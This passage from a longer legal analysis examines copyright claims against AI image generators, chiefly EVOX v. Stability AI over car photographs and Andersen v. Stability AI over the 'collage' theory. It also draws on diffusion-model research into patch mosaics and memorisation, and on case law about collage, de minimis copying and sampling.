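The European result is the hardest to predict. A judge would look in the output for the photographer's creative elements, which include the chair in the pool, the viewpoint and the moment she chose, and would disregard whether the pictures give the same overall impression. The photographer would surely recognise those elements in a picture of a dark chair on dry rocks, but a stranger might see only the same idea carried out by someone else.

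Small changes to the example could change the outcome. If the generator had put a white kitchen chair in a pool on the left, at the same angle to the sea, the photographer would have a serious claim under every test, even with a different sky. If neither picture had a chair, they would share only a lighthouse, a low angle and evening light. Many photographers have made those choices, so she would probably lose under every test.

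## EVOX v. Stability AI: car photographs and the claim to a photographic look

EVOX Productions, a small company in Chino, California, has photographed nearly every car model sold in the United States since model year 2000. Car dealers and websites such as Kelley Blue Book pay to license the pictures. On 2 July 2026 EVOX sued Stability AI and several other companies in the federal court for the Central District of California. It alleges that they trained image generators on its photographs and that the generators now produce infringing pictures of cars.

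EVOX argues that the generators show cars the way it does, from the same height and angle and in the same light, and that this combination of choices is its protected expression. Its comparisons do not depend on an output that repeats one of its photographs detail for detail. EVOX has more than 100,000 pictures that share a look, whereas the imagined lighthouse photographer had a single picture with an unusual chair in it.

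The other defendants are Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion; DeviantArt, an online art community whose DreamUp generator runs on it; and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. EVOX Productions says in its *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) that it found links to at least 103,957 of its registered photographs in LAION-2B-en, the English-language part of LAION-5B, or roughly one in 20,000 of the links there. These links all lead to other automotive companies' websites. Many contain EVOX's own file names, so the match between links and photographs looks fairly reliable.

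### The studio and the Ford Explorer

A polished car is awkward to photograph because it reflects its surroundings. EVOX built a studio with curved white walls and no visible edges, so that the background seems endless. The photographers use a laser to centre the car on a motorised turntable. Grey walls around the turntable create soft grey reflections on the car's sides, with brighter highlights above them, which bring out the shape of the bodywork without tinting the paint. In recent years EVOX has also photographed cars on location and enhanced the studio effect by computer. It says it has invested more than $54 million in its photo library.

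In its complaint, EVOX places its photograph of a 2021 Ford Explorer beside pictures of the same car from Stability's, Runway's and DeviantArt's generators. It does the same with an Audi, a Lexus, a BMW, a Nissan and a Toyota. EVOX accepts that it has no rights in the Explorer's appearance. It says the similarity lies in the camera angle, the camera's height at the top of the wheel wells, the precise rotation of the car, the white background with grey reflections, the overhead lighting, the soft-edged shadow and the absence of reflections on the windows.

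EVOX argues that this comparison meets both of the Ninth Circuit's tests. For the extrinsic test, it alleges objective similarities in "each of these individually protectable elements" and in their combination. For the intrinsic test, it alleges that an ordinary observer would recognise the "total concept and feel" of the specific photograph in each output.

The extrinsic half is awkwardly worded, since elsewhere in the same complaint EVOX disclaims any monopoly over single elements such as a white background or a three-quarter front angle. It largely has to, because under *Rentmeester* no such element is protected in isolation, so EVOX can rely only on the combination. The intrinsic half is more useful to EVOX because a judge has to leave overall feel to a jury, but the Ninth Circuit may abolish the intrinsic test when it decides *Sedlik*.

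On 12 October 2026 Stability, Runway and DeviantArt each asked the court to dismiss the claims against them. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) summarises their arguments and gives 11 January 2027 as the hearing date. The court had not ruled when PayAuthors published its summary on 17 October. In response to the Explorer comparison, Stability argues that white backgrounds, camera height and lighting make up a photographic "look", which copyright doesn't protect. The judge may be able to decide that point without further evidence, because the pictures are in the complaint. The trial judge in *Rentmeester* dismissed that case at the same stage.

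### Which choices are standard

A catalogue photograph has to show a buyer what the car looks like, and this purpose explains a good deal of what EVOX claims.

| Element | Practical reason for it | Similarity that would help EVOX |
|---|---|---|
| White background | Keeps attention on the product | Very little, because plain white backgrounds all look alike |
| Three-quarter front view | Shows the front and one side together | The same rotation, closely measured, in many outputs |
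| Camera level with the top of the wheel wells | Shows the side of the car without much of the roof | The same height when the prompt doesn't mention it |
| Soft-edged shadow | Keeps the car from seeming to float | The same outline and the same fading at the edges |
| Grey reflections on the sides | Reveal the curves of shiny panels | The same band in the same place on the same panels |
| Clear windows | Let the buyer see the interior | Very little, unless the interior also matches |

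The grey reflections are probably EVOX's strongest element. They come from walls of a particular shape, and another studio would be unlikely to reproduce the reflections' exact position by accident. The white background and the three-quarter view are the weakest, and EVOX itself cites them as examples of elements it doesn't claim individually.

EVOX replies that photographers can choose from "an almost infinite amount" of angles, heights, distances and lighting set-ups. Those options physically exist, but fewer are commercially useful, since few dealers want a car photographed from directly behind one wheel or in near darkness. A court would want evidence of how many of those choices a competent catalogue photographer would seriously consider.

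EVOX calls itself the leading supplier in its market and says its pictures appear on a very large number of dealers' sites. If white-background car photographs look standard partly because EVOX took so many of them, defendants can't prove that the look is commonplace simply by collecting examples from the web. They would need pictures by other photographers, preferably from before EVOX's library existed.

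Still, EVOX faces a difficulty however much creative freedom a court finds in catalogue photography. If the court finds little, EVOX's pictures get only thin protection, like the vodka bottle photographs. If it finds a lot, protection is broader, but small differences in angle or light begin to look like another photographer's own choices, as they did in *Rentmeester*. EVOX does have one advantage over Rentmeester. An output that gets the Explorer's grille or wheels wrong differs from the photograph only in unprotected subject matter, so a judge who filters properly should not count the mistake in the defendants' favor.

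### Whether a repeated combination is style

The same combination recurs in photographs of sedans, trucks and minivans. EVOX counts this consistency in its favor because it makes the pictures "immediately recognizable", but it may weaken the legal claim. Under *Rentmeester*, copyright protects the arrangement of elements in a particular photograph, and whatever 103,957 photographs of different cars have in common is, almost by definition, more general than the arrangement in any one of them.

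EVOX's own descriptions make this harder to avoid. Its complaint against Stability refers to EVOX's "style", "process" and "creative techniques". EVOX Productions' *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a separate suit against Stanford University, describes the library as a "standardized set" of images whose consistency comes from proprietary methods. A skilled photographer could write those methods down in a page or two, specifying how far to turn the car on a turntable, how high to set the camera and where to stand the grey walls. Copyright would protect the wording of these instructions but would not stop anyone from following them, because section 102(b) excludes procedures and systems from protection.

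Repetition alone doesn't destroy protection, so a cartoonist can draw the same character in a thousand strips and still own it. But a character appears in the pictures, with a face and a costume that another artist can copy, while EVOX's combination is a way of showing cars that other people designed. If each new photograph renewed protection for that method, EVOX could keep it protected for as long as it went on photographing cars.

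For the combination, EVOX cites 17 U.S.C. 103(a), which covers compilations and derivative works. A compilation copyright in the library would protect EVOX's original selection and arrangement of the photographs, which no generator is alleged to reproduce. EVOX presumably means that the elements within each photograph are like the entries in a compilation, as in *Rentmeester*. That argument again depends on individual photographs.

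The list of elements also changes from suit to suit. On 30 July 2026 EVOX sued Midjourney, another image generator company. EVOX Productions' *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement* (2026) includes image focus and how far the front wheels are turned among the shared features, and neither appears in the Explorer comparison. A plaintiff may tailor its list to the outputs it has, but if EVOX owns one definite combination, a court will expect EVOX to describe it the same way in both cases.

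### The need for one photograph

Substantial similarity is judged between two works, so a photographer can't normally combine features from many pictures and compare the total with an output. EVOX's lawyers evidently know this, since they compare the outputs with a registered photograph of the Explorer. The question is whether the comparison depends on anything specific to that photograph.

One could test this by having an expert compare the generated Explorer with EVOX's photographs of the Explorer and other large SUVs, ignoring the shape of the car. If the output is no closer to the Explorer photograph than to the others, the similarity lies in the look they all share. If the reflections on its doors follow those in the Explorer photograph and no other, EVOX has evidence that something in the output came from that photograph.

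EVOX's broadest allegation, that the generators replicate its combination "across every make and model" they generate, weakens its case on this point. Taken literally, that includes cars from before 2000 and cars never sold in America, which EVOX didn't photograph for its library. If a generator gives a 1970s Lada the same treatment, it cannot have copied that treatment from an EVOX photograph of a Lada.

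Trial courts in the Ninth Circuit don't require a perfect match at the pleading stage. General similarities were enough for Alcon's *Blade Runner 2049* claim to proceed. But Alcon had identified a single publicity image, which it calls the film's most recognisable still, according to Loeb & Loeb. EVOX has strong evidence that its photographs were available for training, but much weaker evidence connecting any one of them to an output.

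### Where the look came from

Even a very close resemblance in style would not prove that the style came from EVOX, because other photographers, manufacturers and dealers have also photographed cars against white backgrounds. EVOX's share of the whole training list is tiny, but the figure that matters is its share of the studio car photographs. That share could be large, though EVOX doesn't give it.

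An expert could produce better evidence by asking a generator for hundreds of pictures of named cars, measuring the rotation of the car and the position of the reflections in each, and comparing the results with EVOX's photographs and other studios' work. If the outputs clustered around EVOX's values and away from everyone else's, EVOX would have a respectable case that its pictures were the source. The prompts would have to avoid mentioning a studio, a white background or an angle, because a request for a "three-quarter view, white studio background" itself supplies two of the claimed elements. EVOX's written allegations about the Explorer don't state what prompts produced the images.

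The most direct experiment would be to train two models, one with EVOX's photographs and one without, and see whether the second still produces the look. Training at the scale of Stable Diffusion would be expensive, but smaller models might be informative. If the model trained without EVOX's photographs still produced the look, the defendants could argue that the generator had learned it from car photography in general.

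Such an experiment would test only for copying in fact. EVOX could prove that Stable Diffusion learned to light a car from EVOX's photographs and still lose the output claim, because learning someone's lighting is lawful. The training claim would survive a decision that EVOX doesn't own the look. Stability's main defense to that claim is that training a general-purpose model is fair use as a matter of law.

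### Who made the pictures, and when EVOX should have known

Stability also argues that it makes no infringing copies itself, because its users generate the outputs. EVOX has pleaded contributory infringement as a fallback, and Stability replies that the claim fails under the Supreme Court's intent standard in *Cox v. Sony*. EVOX alleges only "on information and belief" that outside users have made infringing car pictures. If EVOX's own investigators generated the examples in the complaint, those examples show that the tools can produce such pictures, but not that any customer has used them to do so.

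Runway and DeviantArt add that they didn't train the model. This argument seems stronger for DeviantArt, because EVOX's own complaint quotes DeviantArt's chief technology officer as saying that the company "did not fine tune" Stable Diffusion. Runway co-wrote the research paper behind the model, and EVOX alleges that Runway trained its own image generator on LAION's data.

Stability argues that EVOX sued too late, which could end the training claim without any comparison of pictures. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and in the Ninth Circuit the period generally starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. Stability says that Stable Diffusion and the LAION lists were public by October 2022, more than three years before the complaint. EVOX says it discovered the copying in July 2023 and couldn't have found it sooner, because the training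 took place inside the companies' own systems. If the period started then, EVOX sued shortly before it ended.

The Stanford suit may weaken this explanation. In it, EVOX says that it has procedures for monitoring the internet for unauthorised use, and that in September 2020 it found that Stanford researchers had gathered its photographs for an AI project. By 31 May 2023 it had formally agreed with Stanford to suspend the time limit in that dispute. Stability can argue that a company with this experience should have promptly checked a famous public list of training images.

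Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions*, however, describes courts weighing reasonable diligence against the fact that even sophisticated search tools miss infringements. Those tools search web pages, so they would not find a training copy on a private server. A judge may hesitate to decide from the complaint alone whether the claim is late, because the answer depends on what a reasonable company would have done. Even a successful limitations defense would not bar every claim, since each new infringing act has its own three-year period. Claims over recent outputs would be in time, and so might claims over any fresh copies made to train later models.

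### Missing watermarks and *Doe v. GitHub*

EVOX marks its licensed photographs "©EVOX IMAGES" in the lower right corner and embeds ownership details in the files. American law calls this copyright management information. 17 U.S.C. 1202(b) prohibits removing or altering it without permission while knowing, or having reason to know, that doing so will enable or conceal infringement. EVOX points out that the generated car images carry no EVOX mark and infers that the defendants removed it.

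About eleven weeks after EVOX sued, the Ninth Circuit dealt with a similar inference in a case about Copilot and Codex, tools that write computer code. Programmers complained that the tools reproduced their code without attribution. Judge Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, upheld the dismissal of that claim. On the programmers' own allegations, the tools created new works that had never contained the attribution information, so there was none to remove.

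The reasoning fits the Explorer outputs closely. A generator that produces a new picture of a car does not remove EVOX's mark, just as a rival studio does not remove it by taking its own photograph. At one point in this part of its complaint, EVOX alleges that the generators reproduce "virtually identical copies" of its photographs, which would support a stronger removal claim. But that allegation is hard to reconcile with the Explorer comparison, where EVOX asserts only a shared combination of choices.

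*Doe v. GitHub* leaves open a claim about removal during training, because the judges held that the programmers had forfeited that theory and declined to consider it. EVOX makes this claim, alleging that the defendants stripped the mark and the file details from exact copies before, during or after training. Some removal is plausible because developers of early Stable Diffusion versions cropped pictures to a square, and a square cut from the middle of a wide car photograph would lose the lower right-hand corner. EVOX would still have to show that the defendants knew or had reason to know that the cropping would help infringement. According to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*, a California judge dismissed a claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used in training, though the artist may try again.

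EVOX alleges intent in more detail against Midjourney. LAION scored each image for the likelihood that it contained a watermark, and EVOX says the scores let Midjourney pick out watermarked photographs to crop or clean. EVOX also alleges that Stability could have used the same scores to leave watermarked photographs out.

Getty's American suit against Stability is nearly the reverse case, because some outputs contained distorted Getty watermarks. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson let most of that suit proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026). She dismissed a claim under section 1202(a), which covers false copyright information. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026) quotes her reasoning that Getty had described the marks as incidental byproducts of training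 and had not alleged the necessary intent.

EVOX's most straightforward removal claim is against Hugging Face and does not involve generated images. Hugging Face hosts the Stanford Cars dataset, whose 8,144 car pictures include 225 of EVOX's photographs. EVOX alleges that these are exact copies with its ownership information missing and its file names replaced. *Doe v. GitHub* is little help to a defendant who distributes the original photograph.

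### EVOX's other suits

EVOX's action against Stability was the second of four, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *EVOX Productions, maker of car images, enlists 3rd law firm*. The first, the Stanford case, concerns datasets that allegedly contained more than 11,000 of EVOX's photographs, so EVOX does not need to claim a photographic look there.

EVOX does claim one against Midjourney, where its evidence of access is better. It quotes court filings in which Midjourney admitted downloading data from some of the links in LAION-5B and in an earlier list, LAION-400M. EVOX also notes that a company-wide licence for one of its images can cost $1,300 or more, while a Midjourney subscription costs $8 to $120 a month. This difference explains why EVOX regards the generators as a threat to its existence, and it may matter to fair use. It has no bearing on similarity, because photographing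 cars in the same manner as a rival and charging less is not infringement.

The suit against Google, filed on 9 July 2026, is the largest. EVOX Productions' *Opposition to Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026) puts the number of photographs at 1,276,595, of which only 16,008 came through LAION-400M. Google had a licence for most of the others. EVOX alleges that Google broke a condition of that licence by using 1,040,934 photographs to train Nano Banana Pro, its image generator and editor. To win on that allegation, EVOX has to prove what the licence allowed and what Google did with the files, not that any car Nano Banana Pro generates looks like an EVOX photograph.

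## Andersen v. Stability AI: the claim that generators make collages

In January 2023, three full-time artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in the federal court in San Francisco. Kelly McKernan, Karla Ortiz and Sarah Andersen, who draws the comic strip *Sarah's Scribbles*, sued on behalf of a proposed class of American copyright owners whose works had been used to train the companies' products. They claimed that every image from Stable Diffusion infringes copyright because the program can only recombine the pictures in its training set. This claim is much broader than EVOX's, which compares particular outputs with particular photographs.

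### The 2023 complaint

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), filed for the artists, calls Stable Diffusion "a 21st-century collage tool". The artists claim that training stores a compressed copy of every training picture inside the model, and that the software answers a prompt by blending the copies with matching captions into a new picture. They argue that the system uses no other visual information, so every output is a derivative work, meaning a new work based on an existing one. Only the owner of the existing work may authorise a derivative work.

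The artists gave the example of a prompt for a dog wearing a baseball cap while eating ice cream. In the resulting pictures, all the dogs seemed to have caps, but only one seemed to be eating ice cream. The artists said this was because few training images, if any, combine a dog, a cap and ice cream, and the program can't go beyond its training images. The example can also be used against them, because if no training picture combined the three, the one successful output showed a scene that no single artist had supplied.

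The complaint also conflates collage with blending. A collage places pieces side by side, and a viewer may still recognise them. The complaint's illustration blends two photographs of faces into a third face, which may leave nothing recognisable of either. Training also adjusts one set of weights that all the pictures share, contrary to the artists' allegation that it records a separate set of steps for rebuilding each one.

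The artists damaged their case most by conceding that an output was unlikely to be "a close match for any specific image in the training data". That is probably true of most outputs, but it left them arguing that a picture can infringe without resembling anything they had made.

The breadth of the claim had a practical advantage in a class action, which works best when one answer settles every member's case. If every output infringed automatically, a court could decide infringement once for millions of works instead of comparing each work separately, as the ordinary substantial similarity test requires.

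### The October 2023 dismissal

Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint in the Northern District of California's *Order on Motions to Dismiss and Strike* (2023). McKernan and Ortiz had not registered their works, so he dismissed their copyright claims. Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered. He let her proceed with the claim that Stability had copied her work for training, which Stability had not seriously challenged at that stage.

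Orrick found the theory of stored copies unclear. The complaint sometimes compared the model to a folder of billions of image files and sometimes described mathematical methods for reconstructing pictures. He told the artists to define "compressed copies" and to give facts in support. He also doubted that DeviantArt or Midjourney would be liable for offering a model that contained only instructions for making images with "a few elements" of a copyrighted picture.

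The artists argued that they didn't have to show that the outputs were substantially similar to their work. They relied on *Range Road*, a case about a venue where copyrighted songs were performed live and played from a disc. The Ninth Circuit said in that case that similarity was irrelevant because direct copying had been proved. The artists reasoned that because Stability had copied Andersen's pictures whole for training, everything the model produced was necessarily derivative.

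Orrick noted that nobody had observed wholesale copying in the outputs, whereas witnesses had observed the performances in *Range Road*. He also found it implausible that every training image was under copyright, or that every output relied on a copyrighted image. Even if the artists narrowed the claim to outputs that relied on copyrighted images, he was "not convinced" that it could survive without some allegation of substantial similarity.

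The artists' own authorities supported the same conclusion. In one, *Jarvis v. K2* (2007), a ski company had combined a photographer's pictures with other images in collage advertisements. The Ninth Circuit held that the advertisements were derivative works, but it described the photographs in them as "still recognizable", words that Orrick italicized.

His reasoning seems right. Almost every artist draws partly on pictures they have seen, and if "based on" covered all influence, the distinction between ideas and expression would disappear. The artists' answer was that a program has no experience of the world except its training images, but that could prove only copying in fact.

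Orrick nevertheless let the artists amend their complaint. It also alleged that outputs could serve as fakes of an artist's work, which was hard to reconcile with their concession that an output was unlikely to closely match any training image.

### The amended complaint and the August 2024 ruling

The Joseph Saveri Law Firm's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) came a month later. It added seven artists as plaintiffs and Runway as a defendant, and its introduction no longer mentioned collage. The artists now alleged that protected expression from every training image enters the model and that the model can produce substantially similar substitutes for their works. The complaint included some outputs made with the artists' names as prompts and others made by giving the software their pictures.

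The artists also quoted Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. The remark can't be literally true, because a file of that size has no room for every picture, but it was very useful to the artists as an admission by the head of the company.

In a 12 August 2024 order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd*, Judge Orrick of the Northern District of California let the copyright claims proceed against all four companies. Two of the theories are that Stable Diffusion is itself an infringing copy or derivative work, and that distributing it distributes the artists' works. Orrick said both depend on whether the works are present in the model "in some manner". If they are, their form as "algorithmic or mathematical representations" doesn't matter at this stage, just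 as a film remains the same work when it is stored on videotape.

Orrick also allowed a claim that Stability induced its users to infringe. The artists had plausibly alleged that the software "necessarily invokes" copies or protected elements of their works whenever it runs. They relied partly on research in which Stable Diffusion had reproduced some training images. Stability called such results a glitch, while the artists said the system worked that way by design. Orrick left that dispute to be decided later, on the evidence.

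Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion contains anyone's pictures or revive the claim that every output is automatically a derivative work. Runway objected that the artists identified no output substantially similar to a particular registered work, and Midjourney objected that the artists' examples might reflect unregistered pictures or unprotected elements. Orrick answered that the examples only had to make the allegations plausible. Both objections will be more serious once the artists have to prove their case.

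PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that Judge Orrick extended the schedule on 28 September 2026, over Stability's opposition. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. On 29 September 2027 he will hear arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action and on summary judgment, where a judge decides claims that don't need a trial. There is no trial date, and he wrote that he did not expect to allow further delays. The copyright claims continue against all four defendants, as do the trademark-type claims against Midjourney over its use of artists' names and distinctive looks.

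### Why a perfect model would only copy

The experts will have better science to draw on than the lawyers had in January 2023. The most relevant paper is *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024), which set out to explain why diffusion models make new pictures even though a model that did its training task perfectly would never make one.

Recall that training mixes a picture z with noise to give x = a·z + b·ε. To remove the noise, the network in effect has to estimate z. If the training set consists of pictures z₁, z₂ and so on, the estimate with the smallest average error is a weighted average of them:

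ẑ = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − a·zᵢ‖² / 2b²).

The double bars denote the distance between the noisy image and a faded copy of a training picture, and nearer pictures get more weight. If one picture's squared distance is smaller than another's by 10b², it gets e⁵, or about 150, times the weight. When the noise is heavy, b is large and many pictures affect the result. As the noise falls, b shrinks, and a picture only slightly nearer than the others gets almost all the weight. Each step moves the image towards the nearest picture, which increases that picture's weight at the next step, and the process ends in an exact copy of one training image.

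Real models usually produce something else, so they must fall short of this ideal. Kamb and Ganguli looked for the cause in two design properties of convolutional networks, an older and simpler type of image network.

Locality means the network computes each pixel from a limited neighbourhood around it. Pixels at opposite ends of the picture don't directly affect each other, so the patch around one may come to resemble one training image while the patch around the other comes to resemble a different one.

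The network applies the same filters everywhere, so it has translation equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the result by the same amount. A patch of sky from the top left of a training picture can therefore appear at the bottom right of an output. Equivariance alone would yield only shifted copies of whole training images, but combined with locality, it lets the model mix patches from many images and put them almost anywhere.

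The formula for the combined case is nearly the same as before, except that the sum runs over every patch in every training image and the distance is between two patches. The estimate for each pixel is a weighted average of the pixels at the centres of those patches.

The paper's simplest example uses a training set of one black picture and one white picture, with patches three pixels square. A perfect model could produce only those two pictures. The local version can produce any pattern in which each pixel matches the majority colour of the nine pixels in the patch centred on it. A black stripe two pixels wide is allowed because six of the nine pixels in each black pixel's patch are black. A stripe one pixel wide is ruled out because only three of the nine are. The number of permitted patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture, even though the model has learned from just two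 images.

Kamb and Ganguli call the result a "patch mosaic", which sounds much like the artists' collage, but the pieces that match exactly are single pixels. Each pixel in the finished picture has exactly the value of the centre pixel in the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. Those surroundings only have to resemble that patch more than any other. Longer stretches of a training picture appear only if the best matches for neighbouring pixels happen to be neighbouring parts of the same image.

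### How well the theory predicts real outputs

The theory can generate pictures directly from a training set, without training a network. Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the resulting pictures pixel by pixel. They tested two common network designs, ResNet and UNet, on pictures no more than 32 pixels wide. The table gives the median agreement, measured by r², where 1 is a perfect match.

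| Dataset | Pictures | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST | Clothing | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR10 | Animals and vehicles | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | Celebrities' faces | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The best figures in the paper's abstract are slightly higher, at 0.94 for FashionMNIST and 0.95 for CIFAR10. The UNet result for faces comes from a version of the theory without equivariance, in which a patch must stay where it was in the training picture. That makes sense for a dataset where eyes and mouths are nearly always in the same places.

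These results are impressive for such a simple theory, though it needed some tuning. The researchers measured how large a neighbourhood the trained networks used at each stage and set the patch size to match. It started large and shrank to less than about five pixels near the end. The small patches in the late stages also explain a familiar flaw in generated images. Some of the clothing pictures showed trousers with three legs, because one part of the picture was developing into a leg with no information about how many legs there already were.

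Both sides in *Andersen* could use this work. The artists could say that a trained network behaves almost exactly like a program that searches its training pictures for matching patches. The companies could reply that such a program needs access to the pictures when it runs, and the network doesn't. This reply is weaker for a small model trained on CIFAR10 than for Stable Diffusion. CIFAR10's 50,000 training pictures take up about three kilobytes each, or 150 megabytes in all, and a fairly ordinary network could hold much of that. Stable Diffusion has only two bytes per training picture, so it has to rely on what many patches have in common.

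### From small models to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion is also built differently from these networks. Its attention layers let distant parts of a picture influence one another, which breaks the assumption of locality. It responds to text, and it works on a compressed grid in which each position represents a block of eight by eight pixels that the autoencoder has to redraw. Even if the process combined patches of that grid, the finished picture wouldn't be made of pixels cut from photographs.

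Kamb and Ganguli tested one of these differences by comparing their formula with a small network that had attention layers and was trained on CIFAR10. The median agreement over 100 images fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a formula that only copies whole training pictures. In the largest group of examples, the network seemed to turn the patch mosaic into a coherent object by smoothing the background and sharpening the foreground. They left a full account of attention to future research.

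Later papers extend the idea. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) applies it to models that follow instructions, and to abstract features such as style and content as well as areas of a picture. A "piece" might then be a way of lighting a scene, which is much closer to an unprotected idea than to a scrap of photograph. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) finds a similar patch-matching rule for models that build images from a fixed set of tokens. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) brings several such theories into one framework. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) describes the outputs of local models as a kind of mosaic of training data.

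The main challenge comes from *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026). They trained variants of one UNet on the same 1,000 celebrity faces and had each generate images from the same noise. Pooling layers shrink the picture inside the network so that each output pixel can depend on more of it. The standard network, which has three of these layers, made new and fairly realistic faces. With four, the network mostly reproduced training pictures, and with two it produced badly distorted faces. Other small changes also altered the results a great deal, without changing how much of the picture each output pixel could depend on.

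They also tried networks that process the whole image at once instead of working on local patches. A network with a middle layer of 1,000 units copied the training pictures, but networks with 500 or 100 units produced new ones. So a model can make new images without assembling local patches, and the collage description can't be true of diffusion models in general.

This could matter in *Andersen*, where the companies used several versions of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney also trained its own models. At the pleading stage, Orrick treated the versions alike because of their common training, but said their differences might be legally significant. A thousand faces is a very small training set, and the effect may be weaker at full scale. Still, if one extra layer can make a generator copy faces instead of producing new ones, an expert who has tested one generator should be cautious about testifying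 on another.

### Collages made by people

Even if the artists proved that Stable Diffusion assembles its outputs from pieces of training pictures, they would not necessarily have proved infringement, because the law doesn't treat every use of someone else's picture in a collage as infringing. Three Second Circuit decisions show that the outcome depends heavily on what the new work takes and why.

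Later cases about reused photographs start from *Rogers v. Koons* (1992), though it isn't strictly about a collage. Art Rogers had photographed a couple on a bench holding a row of German shepherd puppies, and the picture appeared on a notecard. The artist Jeff Koons tore the copyright notice off the card and sent the card to a workshop in Italy with instructions to copy the picture as a painted wooden sculpture. He made the puppies blue and put flowers in the couple's hair. The court held that he had infringed, because he had taken Rogers's composition, poses and expressions as well as the idea of a couple with puppies. Koons said the sculpture was a satire on consumer society, but the court answered that a parody has to comment at least partly on the work it copies.

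Koons won the next case, *Blanch v. Koons* (2006), on fair use. For his painting *Niagara*, he had scanned a magazine photograph by Andrea Blanch of a woman's legs resting on a man's lap in an aircraft cabin. He kept only the lower legs and sandals, turned them to hang downwards, and set them beside three other pairs of legs above a landscape of desserts and waterfalls. The court reasoned that Koons had used the legs as raw material for a comment on advertising and appetite, and that he could explain why he wanted an existing photograph. He had also left out the cabin and the man's lap, which the court regarded as Blanch's main creative decisions.

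*Cariou v. Prince* (2013) was more favourable to artists who borrow. Richard Prince had torn portraits of Rastafarians from a book by the photographer Patrick Cariou, then enlarged them, painted over them and combined them with other pictures. The court considered how a reasonable viewer would perceive the works and found that 25 of the 30 were fair use, even though Prince had disclaimed any intention to comment on Cariou's photographs. It sent the other five back to the trial judge because Prince had changed the photographs less. One was essentially a Cariou portrait with a guitar pasted on and blue shapes over the eyes and mouth. The parties settled before the judge ruled on them.

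*Cariou* has been a less reliable guide since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which gives less weight to a new meaning or message. But in all three cases the photographer could point to a recognisable part of a photograph in the new work, which is why fair use mattered. The defence may never be needed for a generated image that contains no recognisable part of anyone's picture.

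These cases also show that the word "collage" can hurt the artists' case as well as help it. It implies that the maker used other people's pictures, but courts have often ruled for collage artists accused of infringement. The companies would have trouble relying on those rulings too. Koons could tell the court why he chose Blanch's photograph, but a generator has no reasons, and its user usually doesn't know which photographs contributed to the output.

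### Copying too small to count

American courts also ignore trivial copying, under a rule called *de minimis*. If someone takes too little protected expression for an ordinary audience to notice, the two works are not substantially similar, so the rule is part of the test for infringement, not a separate defense.

In two cases from the 1990s about pictures shown on screen, whether viewers could recognise the work mattered more than how long it appeared. In one, a poster of a story quilt by Faith Ringgold hung on the set of a television comedy. It was visible for less than 27 seconds in total, but viewers could see it clearly enough to recognise its subject and style, so the copying was not trivial. In the other, photographs by Jorge Sandoval appeared in the background of the film *Seven* for about 35 seconds. They were so dark and out of focus that viewers could barely make them out, and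 Sandoval lost.

The Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to music in *Newton v. Diamond* (2004). The Beastie Boys had sampled six seconds of a flute recording. They had licensed the recording but not the composition, from which the sample took three notes. The court held that an average audience would not recognise the composer's contribution in so short a passage.

The argument that copying was trivial won't excuse the copies made for training. In *Bell v. Wilmott* (2021), a photograph of the Indianapolis skyline had remained on a company's server, where only someone with its exact web address could find it. The Ninth Circuit held that whether copying is trivial depends on how much of the work the defendant copied, not on how little the defendant used it. Copying a whole photograph is therefore not trivial, and training begins by downloading whole photographs.

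Courts can also add small takings together if they come from the same owner's work. A trivia book about the television comedy *Seinfeld* used fragments from 84 episodes, and the Second Circuit treated the series as one work and found that the total was far from trivial. A photographer might use that reasoning if an output drew many pieces from a single picture, but it does not help a thousand photographers whose pictures each supplied one piece.

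### Pelham and recognisable samples

European law makes a comparable distinction for music samples. In 1997 the German producer Moses Pelham looped a two-second rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall" under a song by the rapper Sabrina Setlur. In *Pelham* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the producer of a recording can object to even a very short sample, unless the artist using it has altered it until it is "unrecognisable to the ear".

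The recognisability test in *Mio* comes from *Pelham*, a case about sampling. Kraftwerk's right in its recording required no originality, so two seconds of drumming were enough. A photographer who relies on an author's copyright has to show that the recognisable fragment also expresses free and creative choices. Germany also gives photographers a shorter-lasting right in ordinary snapshots, which requires no originality and so looks more like Kraftwerk's right. How far *Pelham* would apply to small pieces of such a snapshot is an open question.

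The case returned to the Court because EU law has an exception for pastiche, which Germany added to its copyright act in 2021. The German judges asked whether pastiche covers any creative reuse. In April 2026 the Court answered that it does not, although it can cover sampling. The new work must evoke the earlier one while differing noticeably from it, and must use the earlier work's protected elements for a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. A tribute, an imitation of style, humour or criticism may qualify.

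Under the two rulings, an unrecognisable fragment needs no exception because it doesn't infringe. A recognisable one may qualify as pastiche, but only if the new work visibly engages with its source. A fragment that ends up in a generated image by accident is therefore unlikely to qualify, since a user who doesn't know it is there can hardly have intended a tribute. A user who asks for a play on a famous photograph has a better argument for pastiche.

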